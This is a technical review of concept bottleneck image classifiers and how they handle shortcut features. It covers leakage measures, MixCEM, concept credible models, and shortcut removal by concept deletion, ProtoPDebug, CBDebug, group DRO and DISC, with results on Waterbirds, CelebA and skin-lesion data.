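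With this loss, the hybrid CBM with 22 CUB concepts and 500 unnamed values was about 26 percentage points more accurate than an independent CBM, and both models gave the most weight to nearly the same concepts. Their average AUCs for detecting the concepts were also almost the same (93.65% and 93.90%). In tests with 112 concepts, which describe each species completely, leaky models benefited from interventions even without the extra loss, though some only slightly. Leakage therefore seems to harm interventions mostly when the concept list is incomplete.

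### Whether users can follow the prediction

The main objection to leakage is that a person who sees only the concept scores can no longer work out how the model reached its label. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a tissue sample. Its concepts include tumour grade, which is how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread to other parts of the body, but no concept covers this. If the model stores clues about the spread in its concept scores, a doctor who corrects the tumour grade may unknowingly change those clues too.

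Makonnen and colleagues object that a leaky score cannot be read as the probability that the concept is present. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates this with a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its "young" score because this helps it predict "male". The paper adds that such leaks are hard to detect because they do not directly lower the model's performance.

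These examples concern extra information inside a named score, so they are a weaker objection to a hybrid CBM, which has separate values to hold that information. A doctor could correct the tumour grade in a hybrid model without changing its estimate of the spread. But the concept explanation would still not mention the spread, even if the treatment had been chosen because of it.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that experts sometimes explain only part of their own reasoning. This is reasonable, but users need to know that the explanation is partial, and preferably how much is missing.

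Espinosa Zarlenga also complains, with some justification, that critics rarely say what measurement would show that leakage makes a model less interpretable. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, propose one for models with a side channel, such as the unnamed values of a hybrid CBM. They run the model on each image twice. The first run is normal. In the second, they replace the side channel's values with a distribution that doesn't depend on the image, for instance the average over the training set. Their sidechannel independence score is the share of images that get the same label both times:

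$$\mathrm{SIS} = \Pr(\hat{y}_{\text{normal}} = \hat{y}_{\text{concepts only}})$$

The score is easy to explain to a user, since a score of 60% means the label would change for 40% of images if the model had only its concepts. It is also easy to estimate, though the estimate is less precise than Debot and Marra state. They give a margin of 2 percentage points for a score of 60% on 1,000 test images, but the inequality they use gives a margin of about 4.

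Debot and Marra report that existing models trained only for accuracy depend heavily on their side channels. Adding a loss that penalises differences between the two runs made the models depend less on the side channels and respond better to interventions. They also argue that maximising a model's use of its concepts isn't enough, because the model can still depend on the side channel. The same limitation applies to the evidence from the hybrid CBM's five largest weights, which shows that the head uses the concepts but not how often the 500 unnamed values change the label. The independence score would measure that directly.

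A score can be low even when the concept list is complete. Debot and Marra point out that a model with a linear head may use the side channel to compute combinations of concepts that the head cannot.

Like the leakage score, the independence score does not detect shortcuts. If Models B and C held their hidden feature in a separate side channel, the version with the background would score 77% on the training data and the version with wing shape 74%. The background model, which fails after deployment, would therefore look slightly better. In the original B and C, the hidden feature is in a foot score, and there is no side channel to switch off. Debot and Marra assume that other measures already prevent this kind of leakage.

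### Sufficiency on biased data

The sufficiency condition requires the unnamed values to hold all the label information that the image adds to the concepts. In biased training data, this information includes the shortcut. The table applies $L_{\text{int}}$ to the bird example, with feet as the only concept and different features in the unnamed values. It assumes the head makes the best possible use of its inputs.

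| Unnamed values hold | Lowest $L_{\text{int}}$ in training (bits) | Accuracy in training | Accuracy after deployment | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.72 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Wing shape | 0.36 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Background | 0.23 | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Both | 0.13 | 96.7% | 85% | 72% |

The loss is lower with the background than with wing shape, and lowest with both. Sufficiency requires 0.59 bits beyond what the feet provide. Wing shape supplies only 0.36 bits, so the most robust model in the table does not meet the sufficiency condition, while the least robust model comes closer. A model with enough capacity would learn to store both wing shape and background, and its accuracy on birds with the wrong background would be 72% instead of 90%.

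On data where the background is unrelated to the class, the same condition requires only 0.36 bits, and wing shape provides all of that information. The condition is therefore sound if the data contain no shortcut, but to collect such data, someone must already have found the shortcut.

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcut learning is a legitimate concern but sets it aside, because all deep networks are prone to it and treating it as a form of leakage could obscure where shortcuts come from. This is right about the cause, since a network without concepts would also learn the background from these photographs. But one reason to use a CBM is that people can spot a shortcut in its explanation, as they can with Model A. A hybrid CBM that stores the background in an unnamed value can meet the definition of benign leakage, yet its users could not see the background in the list of concepts. "Benign"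 here means only that the leakage is compatible with accurate labels and useful interventions on data like the training data, so benign leakage may still be unsafe when conditions change.

### Leakage poisoning

Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) had already studied that problem in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, which compared ordinary CBMs with vector-based concept embedding models. They tested both types of model on normal images and on images with salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels), then corrected the concepts. With all concepts corrected, the ordinary CBM was as accurate on noisy images as on normal ones, but the concept embedding model was still much less accurate on the noisy images.

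An intervention on an ordinary CBM sets a score to a fixed value that doesn't depend on the image, so once every score has been corrected, nothing from the noisy image reaches the head. In a concept embedding model, an intervention chooses between two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and the network computes both from the image. The chosen vector therefore still contains information from the image, including the effects of the noise. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

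A shortcut can have the same effect. If the hybrid version of Model B, which encodes the background in an unnamed value, fails to detect the webbed feet of a duck on a lawn, a person can correct the webbed-feet score. But the unnamed value still indicates land, so even after the correction, the head that best fits the training data gives "landbird" a probability of 0.83.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues describe a trade-off between two goals. The first is that label accuracy should not depend on whether the concept list is complete. This requires some information to bypass the concepts and remain after an intervention. The second is that a model whose concepts have been corrected should be at least as accurate as the best predictor that sees only those corrected concepts, even on unfamiliar images. The model can miss this second goal if the information that bypasses the concepts is misleading.

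Their own model, MixCEM, tries to let the extra information through only when the image looks familiar. It builds the vectors for each concept from two parts:

$$\mathbf{c}_i = \bar{\mathbf{c}}_i + \big(1 - H(\hat{p}_i)\big)\, r_i(x)$$

The fixed part $\bar{\mathbf{c}}_i$ is the same for every image, while the residual $r_i(x)$ varies. $H(\hat{p}_i)$ is the entropy in bits of the predicted concept probability, so the residual shrinks as the detector becomes less certain. At a probability of 0.99 the model keeps 92% of the residual, at 0.8 it keeps 28%, and at 0.5 it keeps none of it. During training, MixCEM also drops residuals at random and learns to predict the label from the true concepts and the fixed parts alone.

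On CUB with a quarter of the concepts, MixCEM labelled 74.5% of normal images correctly, about the same as a concept embedding model (74.4%) and far more than a joint CBM (56.5%). When the researchers added noise to 5% of the pixels and corrected no concepts, both MixCEM and the concept embedding model did badly, though MixCEM was somewhat more robust (29.7% accuracy against 24.1%). MixCEM's advantage was much larger after the researchers corrected concepts, particularly on a dataset of animal photographs with nine-tenths of the concepts missing.

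They also tested MixCEM on TravelingBirds, the dataset with reshuffled backgrounds. When the concept list was incomplete and every available concept was corrected, MixCEM beat IntCEM, an embedding model with a loss designed to improve interventions, by more than 10 percentage points. When the list was complete and no concepts were corrected, ProbCBM did better than MixCEM on the reshuffled scenes. ProbCBM also uses vectors that are the same for every image, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that such vectors help against shortcuts by blocking information unrelated to the concepts.

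That explanation is more convincing for shortcuts than one based on the uncertainty gate. The gate closes when noise makes the concept detectors less certain, but a sharp photograph of a duck on a lawn may leave the "webbed feet" detector fully confident. The gate then stays open, and the residual can pass information about the lawn to the head. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did not test the gate separately in this situation.

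Their experiments measured label accuracy and concept detection under changed conditions, but not how much of each prediction the concepts explain. The design suggests that the concept explanation should be more complete when the gate is closed, because the label then depends only on the concept probabilities and the fixed vectors. When the gate is open, as it is for familiar images, the explanation can be as incomplete as in other leaky models.

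### Concept credible models

An older approach aims to let a model use helpful unnamed features without using the shortcut. In *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*, Wang, Jabbour and colleagues (2022) divide the information in an image into known concepts $C$ (the feet in the bird example), useful unknown concepts $U$ (the wing shape) and a shortcut $S$ (the background). They assume that nobody knows what the shortcut is, so an engineer can't remove it from the data.

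To see why ordinary training fails, suppose the correct answer is $Y = C + U$, and $S$ always equals $C$ in the training data. Every prediction of the form

$$\hat{Y} = (1-t)\,C + U + t\,S$$

then fits the data perfectly, whatever the value of $t$. The solution with the smallest squared weights has $t = 0.5$, so it divides the credit equally between the concept and the shortcut. A CBM that uses only $C$ avoids the shortcut but loses $U$.

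Wang and colleagues propose two remedies. CCM RES first trains a CBM, then trains a second network on the part of the label that the CBM gets wrong. If the shortcut is unrelated to the unknown concepts, it can't help predict these errors, so training should not lead the second network to learn it. If the two are correlated, the second network can use the shortcut in place of the unknown concepts, and the method may fail.

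CCM EYE instead trains one linear head on both the concepts and the features of an ordinary network, and adds a penalty on the weights:

$$J = \lVert\theta_x\rVert_1 + \sqrt{\lVert\theta_x\rVert_1^2 + \lVert\theta_c\rVert_2^2}$$

The weights $\theta_x$ on the unnamed features appear in both terms, but the weights $\theta_c$ on the concepts appear in only one. A single weight of 1 gives a penalty of 2 on an unnamed feature and 1 on a concept, so training favors concepts whenever they would predict as well. Wang and colleagues use the strongest penalty that does not make the model significantly less accurate than a standard network on validation data that contain the shortcut.

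They tested both methods on CUB with image noise as the shortcut. In the biased data, the amount of noise in a photograph depended on the species, and the clean test data had no such link.

| Model | Accuracy, biased data | Accuracy, clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 75.7% | 55.8% |
| CBM | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Concepts and unnamed features, no penalty | 76.0% | 69.7% |
| CCM RES | 75.6% | 76.0% |
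| CCM EYE | 76.0% | 75.2% |

Comparing the CBM with the two CCMs is like choosing between D and C. All three models are robust to the noise, and unnamed features add about 3 percentage points on clean data. Espinosa Zarlenga's experiment found a much larger difference of 26 points, but it used a far shorter concept list and had no shortcut to avoid.

These results depend on the assumptions that the concepts do not respond to the shortcut and that the shortcut gives no further information about the label once the concepts are known. Wang and colleagues designed the main CUB test to satisfy both. When they broke the first assumption by training the concept detectors on biased data, their methods still did better than the others unless the bias was extreme. When they broke the second by replacing some concepts with random numbers, their methods again did better until no useful concepts were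 left.

The bird example badly violates the second assumption, because the background adds 0.49 bits of information about the class beyond what the feet provide. A standard network that used all three features would reach 96.7% accuracy on the biased validation data, compared with 90% for one that ignored the background. The rule for choosing the penalty would therefore work against robustness by rejecting any penalty strong enough to remove the background, since that penalty would make the model significantly less accurate on those data.

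A test on chest x-rays was closer to this situation. The models had to detect pulmonary edema (excess fluid in the lungs), and the shortcut was the patient's sex. Wang and colleagues selected training data in which sex and edema had a correlation of 0.65, then varied the correlation in the test data from −1 to 1. All the models did much worse when the correlation reversed, though CCM EYE did better overall than the alternatives. When the training correlation was stronger, the plain CBM did better on test data that were very different from the training data.

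The "concepts" in the x-ray test were 2,048 features from a network that detects enlarged hearts, so they had no names a doctor could read. Wang and colleagues did not try to interpret the unknown concepts in either experiment. They warn that people still need to examine what the model has learned as unknown concepts, because these can include a shortcut that adds information to the known ones.

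## Deleting a shortcut concept and retraining the model

The simplest way to stop a CBM from using a shortcut is to read its concept list and delete the concepts that shouldn't influence its predictions. A bird expert might delete "lake" and "forest". If the head is linear, deleting a concept means setting its weight to zero, so its score no longer affects any label. The expert can then use the model as is or have it retrained without those concepts.

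*Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (2023) applies concept deletion to PIP-Net, an image classifier whose concepts are small patches it finds in the training images without concept labels. The patches made problems such as stray text in an x-ray easy to spot, and people could correct the model by disabling unwanted patches. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* offers a way to remove concepts from a trained CBM without retraining it from scratch.

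### Why deletion alone can fail

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) explains that deletion can fail when the remaining concepts still carry information from the deleted ones, as in Model B, which kept using the background through a foot score. An earlier version, *Debugging Concept Bottlenecks through Intervention*, warns that deletion is not enough when the detector is incomplete or its concepts are entangled.

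The model may also have relied so heavily on the deleted concepts that the remaining ones contribute little to its predictions. Suppose a head computes 3 × "lake" + 0.5 × "webbed feet" − 1.5 and predicts "waterbird" when the total is positive. A duck on a lake that scores 0.9 on both concepts gets 1.65. Without "lake", the total is at most −1 because "webbed feet" can add at most 0.5, so the model labels every bird a landbird.

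Retraining the head would solve this problem, because the head could give the feet more weight and change the constant. But if the training photographs stay the same, the background still predicts the label as well as before, so retraining favors weights that use any background information in the remaining scores.

### Noticing the shortcut

An expert can delete a shortcut only after noticing it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people notice shortcuts. Their networks had no concept layer, so separate methods produced the explanations after training.

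To be certain of what a network relied on, they planted the shortcuts themselves. For example, they stamped a hospital tag on every hand x-ray of a child before puberty and trained a network to classify bone age. They counted the network as relying on the tag if adding it to other x-rays changed more than 85% of the predictions to "pre-puberty". Their other shortcuts were a striped pattern and a blurred background.

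Saliency maps highlighted the tag in x-rays that contained it, but they partly highlighted it even for networks that did not rely on it. TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user supplies, detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but it detected the blur poorly even when they supplied it. When the researchers tested only ordinary concepts, TCAV's results did not differ significantly between flawed and sound networks.

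Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. For a classifier with a planted shortcut, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. The median fell to 2, low enough to suggest rejection, only among people who used TCAV and had heard about possible shortcuts beforehand.

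A CBM's explanation can reveal an unsuspected shortcut only if the shortcut has its own concept. If the concept list has no entry for a hospital tag, the model can still use the tag through other concepts, and the expert will find no tag concept to delete.

### Forbidding a patch with ProtoPDebug

Deletion can also fail when a model finds its own concepts, because retraining can bring the deleted concept back. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) introduces ProtoPDebug to prevent this. It works on ProtoPNets, which compare parts of an image with learned patches, called prototypes, and add up the matches to score each class.

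People inspect the training images that match each prototype best and flag any in which the matching area is a shortcut. ProtoPDebug cuts out these areas, adds them to a forbidden set and retrains the network with an extra loss:

$$\ell_{\text{for}} = \frac{1}{v}\sum_{y}\ \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}^y,\ f \in \mathcal{F}_y} \mathrm{act}(p, f)$$

Here $v$ is the number of classes, $\mathcal{P}^y$ contains the prototypes for class $y$, and $\mathcal{F}_y$ contains the patches forbidden for that class. The activation $\mathrm{act}(p,f)$ increases as prototype $p$ becomes more similar to forbidden patch $f$. A second loss encourages the network to keep prototypes that people marked as good. The procedure repeats until nobody finds another shortcut.

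In one test, Bontempelli and colleagues added coloured squares to the training photographs of three bird species. Given one example of each square to avoid, ProtoPDebug did as well on clean test images as a network trained without the squares. A rival method did worse, even when the researchers marked the relevant pixels in every training image. But ProtoPDebug sometimes learned to use water as a cue, which the researchers had not marked as forbidden.

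The same thing happened in a test with five species and natural backgrounds. The first prototypes included branches and sky. Groups of ten laypeople flagged them with 96% agreement, taking about six seconds per image, and the retrained network mostly avoided them. For one species, however, it used the sea instead, so people had to flag that too. They accepted every prototype after two rounds of correction.

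Bontempelli and colleagues report that the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.56 to 0.69. They also measured how much of each prototype's activation fell on the bird, so this is one of the few experiments to examine both the labels and the concepts of the same models. The reported average rose from 0.68 before debugging to 0.90 after it. The 0.68 seems to cover only the first of each species' two prototypes, and the average over both is 0.72. The improvement is still large, but the measure shows only where in the picture a prototype matches, not which feature of the bird it responds to, such as its wing or colour.

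### How CBDebug changes the training data

ProtoPDebug penalises forbidden patches directly. After an expert has removed the unwanted concepts, CBDebug (Enouen and Galhotra) instead changes the training data to make the shortcut less useful for predicting the label.

CBDebug first records each training image's scores on the concepts the expert removed. If the expert removed "lake" and "forest", each image $i$ has two scores, $v_i$, that describe its background, so nobody has to label the backgrounds by hand.

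The next step, permutation weighting, uses these numbers to decide how much each image should count. CBDebug makes a copy of the data in which it shuffles the class labels at random, which breaks any link between the labels and the background scores. It then trains a classifier $\eta$ to estimate the probability that a given pair of label and scores came from the shuffled copy. The weight of image $i$ is

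$$u_i = \frac{\eta(y_i, v_i)}{1 - \eta(y_i, v_i)}$$

Waterbirds with low "lake" scores are rare in the real data but common in the shuffled copy. For such an image, $\eta$ might be 0.9, which gives a weight of 9. For a waterbird with a high "lake" score, $\eta$ might be 0.2, which gives a weight of 0.25. If the classifier were perfect, the weight would equal

$$\frac{p(y_i)\,p(v_i)}{p(y_i, v_i)}$$

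and the label and the scores would be independent in the weighted data.

The table compares two sets of weights for Waterbirds. The first set contains the average weights that Enouen and Galhotra report for one user's feedback. The second contains the weights that would make the label independent of the true background, which follow from the number of images in each group.

| Group | Training images | Weight needed for independence | CBDebug's average weight |
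|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

CBDebug's weights reduce the correlation between bird type and background but don't remove it. In the original data, 85% of birds on water are waterbirds, compared with 2% of birds on land. With CBDebug's weights, the shares are about 54% and 9%. If bird type and background were independent, both would be 23%. One likely reason for the remaining correlation is that CBDebug gets information about the background only from the scores of the deleted concepts, which may describe it poorly.

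The last step before retraining is to alter some of the images. CBDebug mostly picks images with low weights, because these fit the shortcut. The probability of altering image $i$ is

$$p_i = \left(\frac{u_{\max} - u_i}{u_{\max} - u_{\min}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

with $\gamma = 2$ in most of the experiments. If every image had its group's average weight from the table, CBDebug would alter all waterbirds on water, 85% of landbirds on land, 42% of landbirds on water and no waterbirds on land.

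For PIP-Net, CBDebug pastes patches that match the deleted concepts into the image. For text concepts, it blends the photograph with a generated picture of a deleted concept, such as bamboo, at a ratio of three to one. The class label stays the same, so a duck on a lake is still labeled a waterbird after CBDebug blends in bamboo. However, CBDebug chooses at random which deleted concept to add, so it may also add more water to a picture of a lake.

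### Worst-group accuracy after the repair

Enouen and Galhotra tested CBDebug on PIP-Net and on a post-hoc CBM. PIP-Net used roughly 100 to 200 patches as concepts. The post-hoc CBM had a concept layer on top of a fixed network, CLIP, which can score how well an image matches a piece of text. It used 10 to 30 named concepts from a much longer list of general terms, such as "lake" and "sofa", and bird attributes from CUB.

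They trained each model three times, and six computer science graduate students, two per trained model, marked the concepts they considered spurious. The instructions explained that a wolf detector might rely on snow, and that the post-hoc CBM's concept list deliberately included some possible shortcuts. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about shortcuts that nobody expects. Even with this help, average agreement between students on the post-hoc CBM's Waterbirds concepts was only 51.4%, compared with 97.9% for PIP-Net's patches.

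The table gives accuracy on Waterbirds in percent, with standard deviations. "Plain retraining" means deleting the concepts and then training on the original data.

| Method | PIP-Net, average | PIP-Net, worst group | Post-hoc CBM, average | Post-hoc CBM, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.3 ± 0.3 | 71.9 ± 2.7 | 63.5 ± 1.3 | 25.8 ± 3.0 |
| Deletion only | 92.6 ± 0.4 | 74.4 ± 2.2 | 61.2 ± 18.8 | 13.9 ± 15.8 |
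| Plain retraining | 92.4 ± 0.1 | 72.5 ± 1.0 | 66.9 ± 2.8 | 33.2 ± 6.4 |
| ProtoPDebug | 92.5 ± 0.1 | 71.6 ± 1.9 | – | – |
| Reweighting only | 93.2 ± 0.4 | 74.2 ± 4.8 | 80.0 ± 8.0 | 55.6 ± 15.2 |
| Altered images only | 92.4 ± 0.6 | 75.5 ± 2.9 | 64.5 ± 4.8 | 25.9 ± 11.4 |
| CBDebug | 93.7 ± 0.7 | 79.4 ± 4.3 | 73.6 ± 6.3 | 51.9 ± 16.2 |

Deletion nearly halved the post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy, while PIP-Net's rose slightly. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the post-hoc CBM had so few concepts that it relied on the shortcut instead of other useful ones. The results also varied widely between students and training runs.

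CBDebug doubled the post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy to 51.9%, but that is barely better than the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. The ordinary ResNet-50 of Sagawa and colleagues reached 60.0%. The comparison is rough because the two models use different underlying networks, but CBDebug clearly started from an unusually weak model and fixed only part of the problem.

Reweighting produced the post-hoc CBM's improvement. Altering images had no effect by itself, and adding it to reweighting lowered average accuracy from 80.0% to 73.6%. Worst-group accuracy also fell, from 55.6% to 51.9%, but this drop is much smaller than the spread. For PIP-Net, the two steps worked better together than separately.

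ProtoPDebug did not help PIP-Net, although it had worked well in its original experiments. The comparison may be unfair, because each student gave feedback only once and ProtoPDebug is meant to run for several rounds. It also can't be used on the post-hoc CBM, whose concept layer doesn't change during retraining.

Enouen and Galhotra also compared CBDebug with Learning from Failure, which needs no human feedback because it uses the course of training to estimate which images contradict a shortcut. Learning from Failure gave PIP-Net a worst-group accuracy of 75.4% on Waterbirds, better than deletion and plain retraining but 4 points below CBDebug. On MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs in which the shortcut is whether the scene is indoors, CBDebug was only 1.3 points ahead (57.3% against 56.0%). The human feedback therefore brought a modest gain in accuracy, and it also lets an expert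 choose which concepts to remove.

In further tests, the language model GPT-3.5-turbo replaced the students. One dataset was CelebA, a collection of face photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender. CBDebug raised the post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. Plain retraining raised average accuracy to 79.9%, but worst-group accuracy to only 22.2%.

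Deleting concepts without retraining the model lowered average accuracy on CelebA to 19.9%, far below chance. The original model's main concepts for dark hair were "male face", "blackness", "box" and "building". If GPT-3.5-turbo deleted most of these, the model would have had little evidence left for dark hair and probably labelled nearly everyone blond.

The skin-lesion dataset ISIC has seven possible shortcuts, including rulers and ink marks. On this dataset, CBDebug raised the AUC from 0.39 to 0.58, with a standard deviation of 0.12. Random ranking gives 0.5, so the repaired model was still poor. Altering images without reweighting gave a much lower AUC of 0.19.

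### Whether "orange wings" means orange wings

To see whether the shortcut had disappeared from the explanation, Enouen and Galhotra compared the post-hoc CBM's top concepts for each class. On Waterbirds, the original model's top concepts included "harbor" and "lake" for waterbirds and "forest" and "tree" for landbirds. Plain retraining brought in new background concepts, including "water" and "bamboo". The students had seen only the concepts the model was using, so these others were still available, and using them still helped the head fit the unchanged photographs.

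After CBDebug, the top five concepts for waterbirds were "duck-like body", "hooked seabird beak", "orange wings", "orange eyes" and "orange nape". The top five for landbirds were also bird features, such as "olive crown" and "hawk-like body". Enouen and Galhotra conclude that CBDebug replaced the model's reliance on background with reliance on more robust concepts.

That conclusion relies on worst-group accuracy and on the names of the concepts. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices test whether a score tracks the concept it is named after. Because the concept layer stayed frozen, the repair could change the weight on the "orange wings" score but not the score itself for any given photograph, so if the score responded to something other than orange wings before the repair, it still did afterward.

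Some of the concept names are doubtful. Gulls, terns and albatrosses are mostly white, grey and black, so orange wings and an orange nape are odd evidence for a waterbird. These scores might instead respond to an orange bill or to sand. The "olive crown" score might respond to green leaves as well as to the bird's head.

The lists for the other datasets are even stranger because they include opposites. On MetaShift, the repaired model's top concepts for cats included both "long whiskers" and "short whiskers", and those for dogs included "short snout", "long snout", "wide muzzle" and "narrow muzzle". On CelebA, "less visible roots" and "more visible roots" both appeared for blond hair. If the model could measure these features, it probably wouldn't count opposites toward the same label. The lists make more sense if the scores respond to whiskers, snouts or hair in general, or just to the class.

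Worst-group accuracy cannot show whether the background still matters. The rise from 25.8% to 51.9% is good evidence that the background affects the labels less than before, but the worst group was still about 22 points below the average. Part of that gap could come from birds that are hard to recognise on any background. Comparing waterbirds on land with waterbirds on water would help separate the two causes, but Enouen and Galhotra report only the average and the worst group. If the background still matters, it must act through concepts named after bird features or through background concepts outside the top five, and a reader of the list would not notice either.

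The repair could therefore have made the labels more robust but the explanation less faithful. The original model's explanation, "waterbird, because lake", may well have been true. After the repair, "waterbird, because orange wings" is true only if the orange-wings score measures orange wings. Even if CBDebug removed the background completely, the new scores could rely on an unnamed core feature, as in Model C.

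CBDebug also depends on the accuracy of the concepts the expert deletes. Suppose CLIP's "lake" score rises for ducks as well as for lakes. Permutation weighting would then give less weight to waterbirds that look like ducks and more to those that don't, which would weaken the link between the label and a core feature. Checking the "lake" score on photographs of empty lakes and of ducks on lawns would reveal the problem, but Enouen and Galhotra did not report such a check.

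PIP-Net differs because retraining changed the entire network, including the part that detects concepts. Its concepts are unnamed patches. Enouen and Galhotra show that on Waterbirds, patches of bird features replaced two patches of bamboo among the most active ones. They acknowledge that on MetaShift the patches are less distinct and the change is harder to see. They did not measure how much of the new patches' activation fell on the animal, although Bontempelli and colleagues had done this for ProtoPDebug.

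## Training the concept detectors to ignore a shortcut

CBDebug could not change the post-hoc CBM's frozen concept layer, so a "webbed feet" score that rises when the image shows water will keep doing so until someone retrains the detector. Most training methods that could help come from work on ordinary image classifiers, which output only a label, and researchers have mostly tested whether these methods make label predictions more robust.

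### Giving rare groups more weight

The simplest method gives images from rare groups, such as waterbirds on land, a larger weight in the training loss. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues used on Waterbirds, adjusts the weights during training instead of fixing them in advance. If $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$, the aim is

$$\min_{\text{model}}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_g q_g L_g$$

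where the weights $q_g$ cannot be negative and add up to 1. As *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) points out, the maximum puts all the weight on one group, so training minimises the loss on whichever group the model handles worst.

In a CBM, the result depends on which part of the model the weights affect. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes deep feature reweighting, a low-compute alternative to group DRO that retrains only the last linear layer of a network on a small set of images with balanced groups. In a CBM with a linear head, this would change the head and leave every concept score unchanged.

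Even if the weights affect the detectors' training, they remove the background's correlation with the label, but not necessarily its correlation with a concept. The table shows a hypothetical set of 400 photographs after reweighting.

| Group | Images | Images with webbed feet |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 100 | 90 |
| Waterbirds on land | 100 | 30 |
| Landbirds on water | 100 | 0 |
| Landbirds on land | 100 | 0 |

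Half of each class appears on water, so the background doesn't predict the label. But 45% of the birds on water have webbed feet, compared with 15% of those on land. This could happen if most of the waterbirds on land were herons and other waders, which don't have webbed feet.

Suppose some photographs hide the feet. For a waterbird with hidden feet, the "webbed feet" score that minimises the concept loss is 0.9 on water and 0.3 on land, so training still rewards the detector for using the background. If another concept, "broad bill", is 1 for every waterbird and 0 for every landbird, a head that computes 4 × "broad bill" + 1 × "webbed feet" − 2 labels every bird correctly. Its worst-group accuracy is therefore 100%, yet the contribution of "webbed feet" triples when the same bird moves from land to water. The "webbed feet" score is ideal for these photographs by the definition of Schmalwasser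 and colleagues, because it equals the expected concept value given the image. It would become wrong if herons started to appear on water as often as ducks.

An engineer could also reweight the images for webbed feet. Among the waterbirds on water, each of the ten without webbed feet would need a weight of 4, and each of the 90 with webbed feet a weight of 0.67. But each of CUB's 112 usual concepts would need its own weights, and some combinations of concept, class and background may have no images at all. The problem is smaller in a dataset whose makers pasted the backgrounds at random within each class, because any link between background and feet within a class would then be due to chance. Such chance links can still matter in a small group, such as the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set.

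Group weights also require knowing which group each example belongs to. Delzer and Bender compared five repairs on ordinary classifiers trained on little data with very strong shortcuts, first using true group labels and then labels from an automatic tool. The tool worked poorly with complex features and very small groups. The validation data also had too few examples from rare groups to choose reliably between models. The most consistent repair was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds images changed just enough to flip the network's prediction. They applied group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut. It normally runs from the start of training, so the comparison may understate how well it can work. They measured robustness but could not check concept scores, because their networks had none.

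### Blending the shortcut into other classes

In *Discover and Cure*, Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) add the shortcut to images of the other classes instead of changing how much each image counts. Their method, DISC, also trains an ordinary network, but it uses named concepts to find the shortcuts.

DISC first groups the training images into clusters, called environments, using the representations and predictions of an ordinary network. It then takes a bank of 224 concepts, each with 200 generated pictures, and finds a direction inside the network for each concept. For every environment $j$, it calculates how strongly training on those images alone would push the last layer toward using concept $i$ for its associated class. If that quantity is $t_{ij}$, the concept's sensitivity is

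$$S_i = \mathrm{Var}_j(t_{ij})$$

A high value means the concept helps in some environments and not in others, which DISC treats as a sign of a shortcut. If "bamboo" scores high for landbirds, DISC blends pictures of bamboo into photographs of waterbirds and keeps the waterbird labels. It recalculates the sensitivities throughout training.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for the first three datasets. The skin lesion dataset has too many small groups for that measure, so the last column gives its AUC.

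| Training | Waterbirds | MetaShift (cats and dogs) | FMoW (satellite images) | ISIC (skin lesions), AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.7 | 62.1 | 32.3 | 0.36 |
| Fixed group weights | 76.2 | 60.5 | 30.7 | 0.39 |
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 66.0 | 30.8 | 0.36 |
| DISC | 88.7 | 73.5 | 36.1 | 0.55 |

Group DRO was best on Waterbirds but did no better than ordinary training on the satellite images and skin lesions. DISC did better than ordinary training on every dataset. On Waterbirds, however, Wu and colleagues also gave extra weight to the rare groups, so its score there is not due to the blending alone.

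Wu and colleagues also examined whether the sensitivities identify the right shortcuts. On skin lesions, the most sensitive concepts were "dotted", "stripes" and "stained", which plausibly but loosely match known shortcuts such as gel bubbles, rulers and ink. When they removed "bamboo" and "forest" from the concept bank, the top concepts for landbirds changed from "bamboo", "forests" and "flowerpot" to "canopy", "ground" and "plant", while worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. They suggest that the directions for "forest" and "canopy" share features such as greenness. This overlap helps the repair work when the concept bank has gaps, but in a CBM it could give a score a misleading name.

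The sensitivities of the main shortcut concepts fell almost to zero during training. This is weak evidence that the network stopped using them, because DISC uses the same measure to select its blended images. A shortcut that is equally useful in every environment would also have a variance of zero. In one variant, Wu and colleagues calculated the sensitivities only once. On the satellite and skin-lesion images, this removed the strongest shortcuts but could make others worse.

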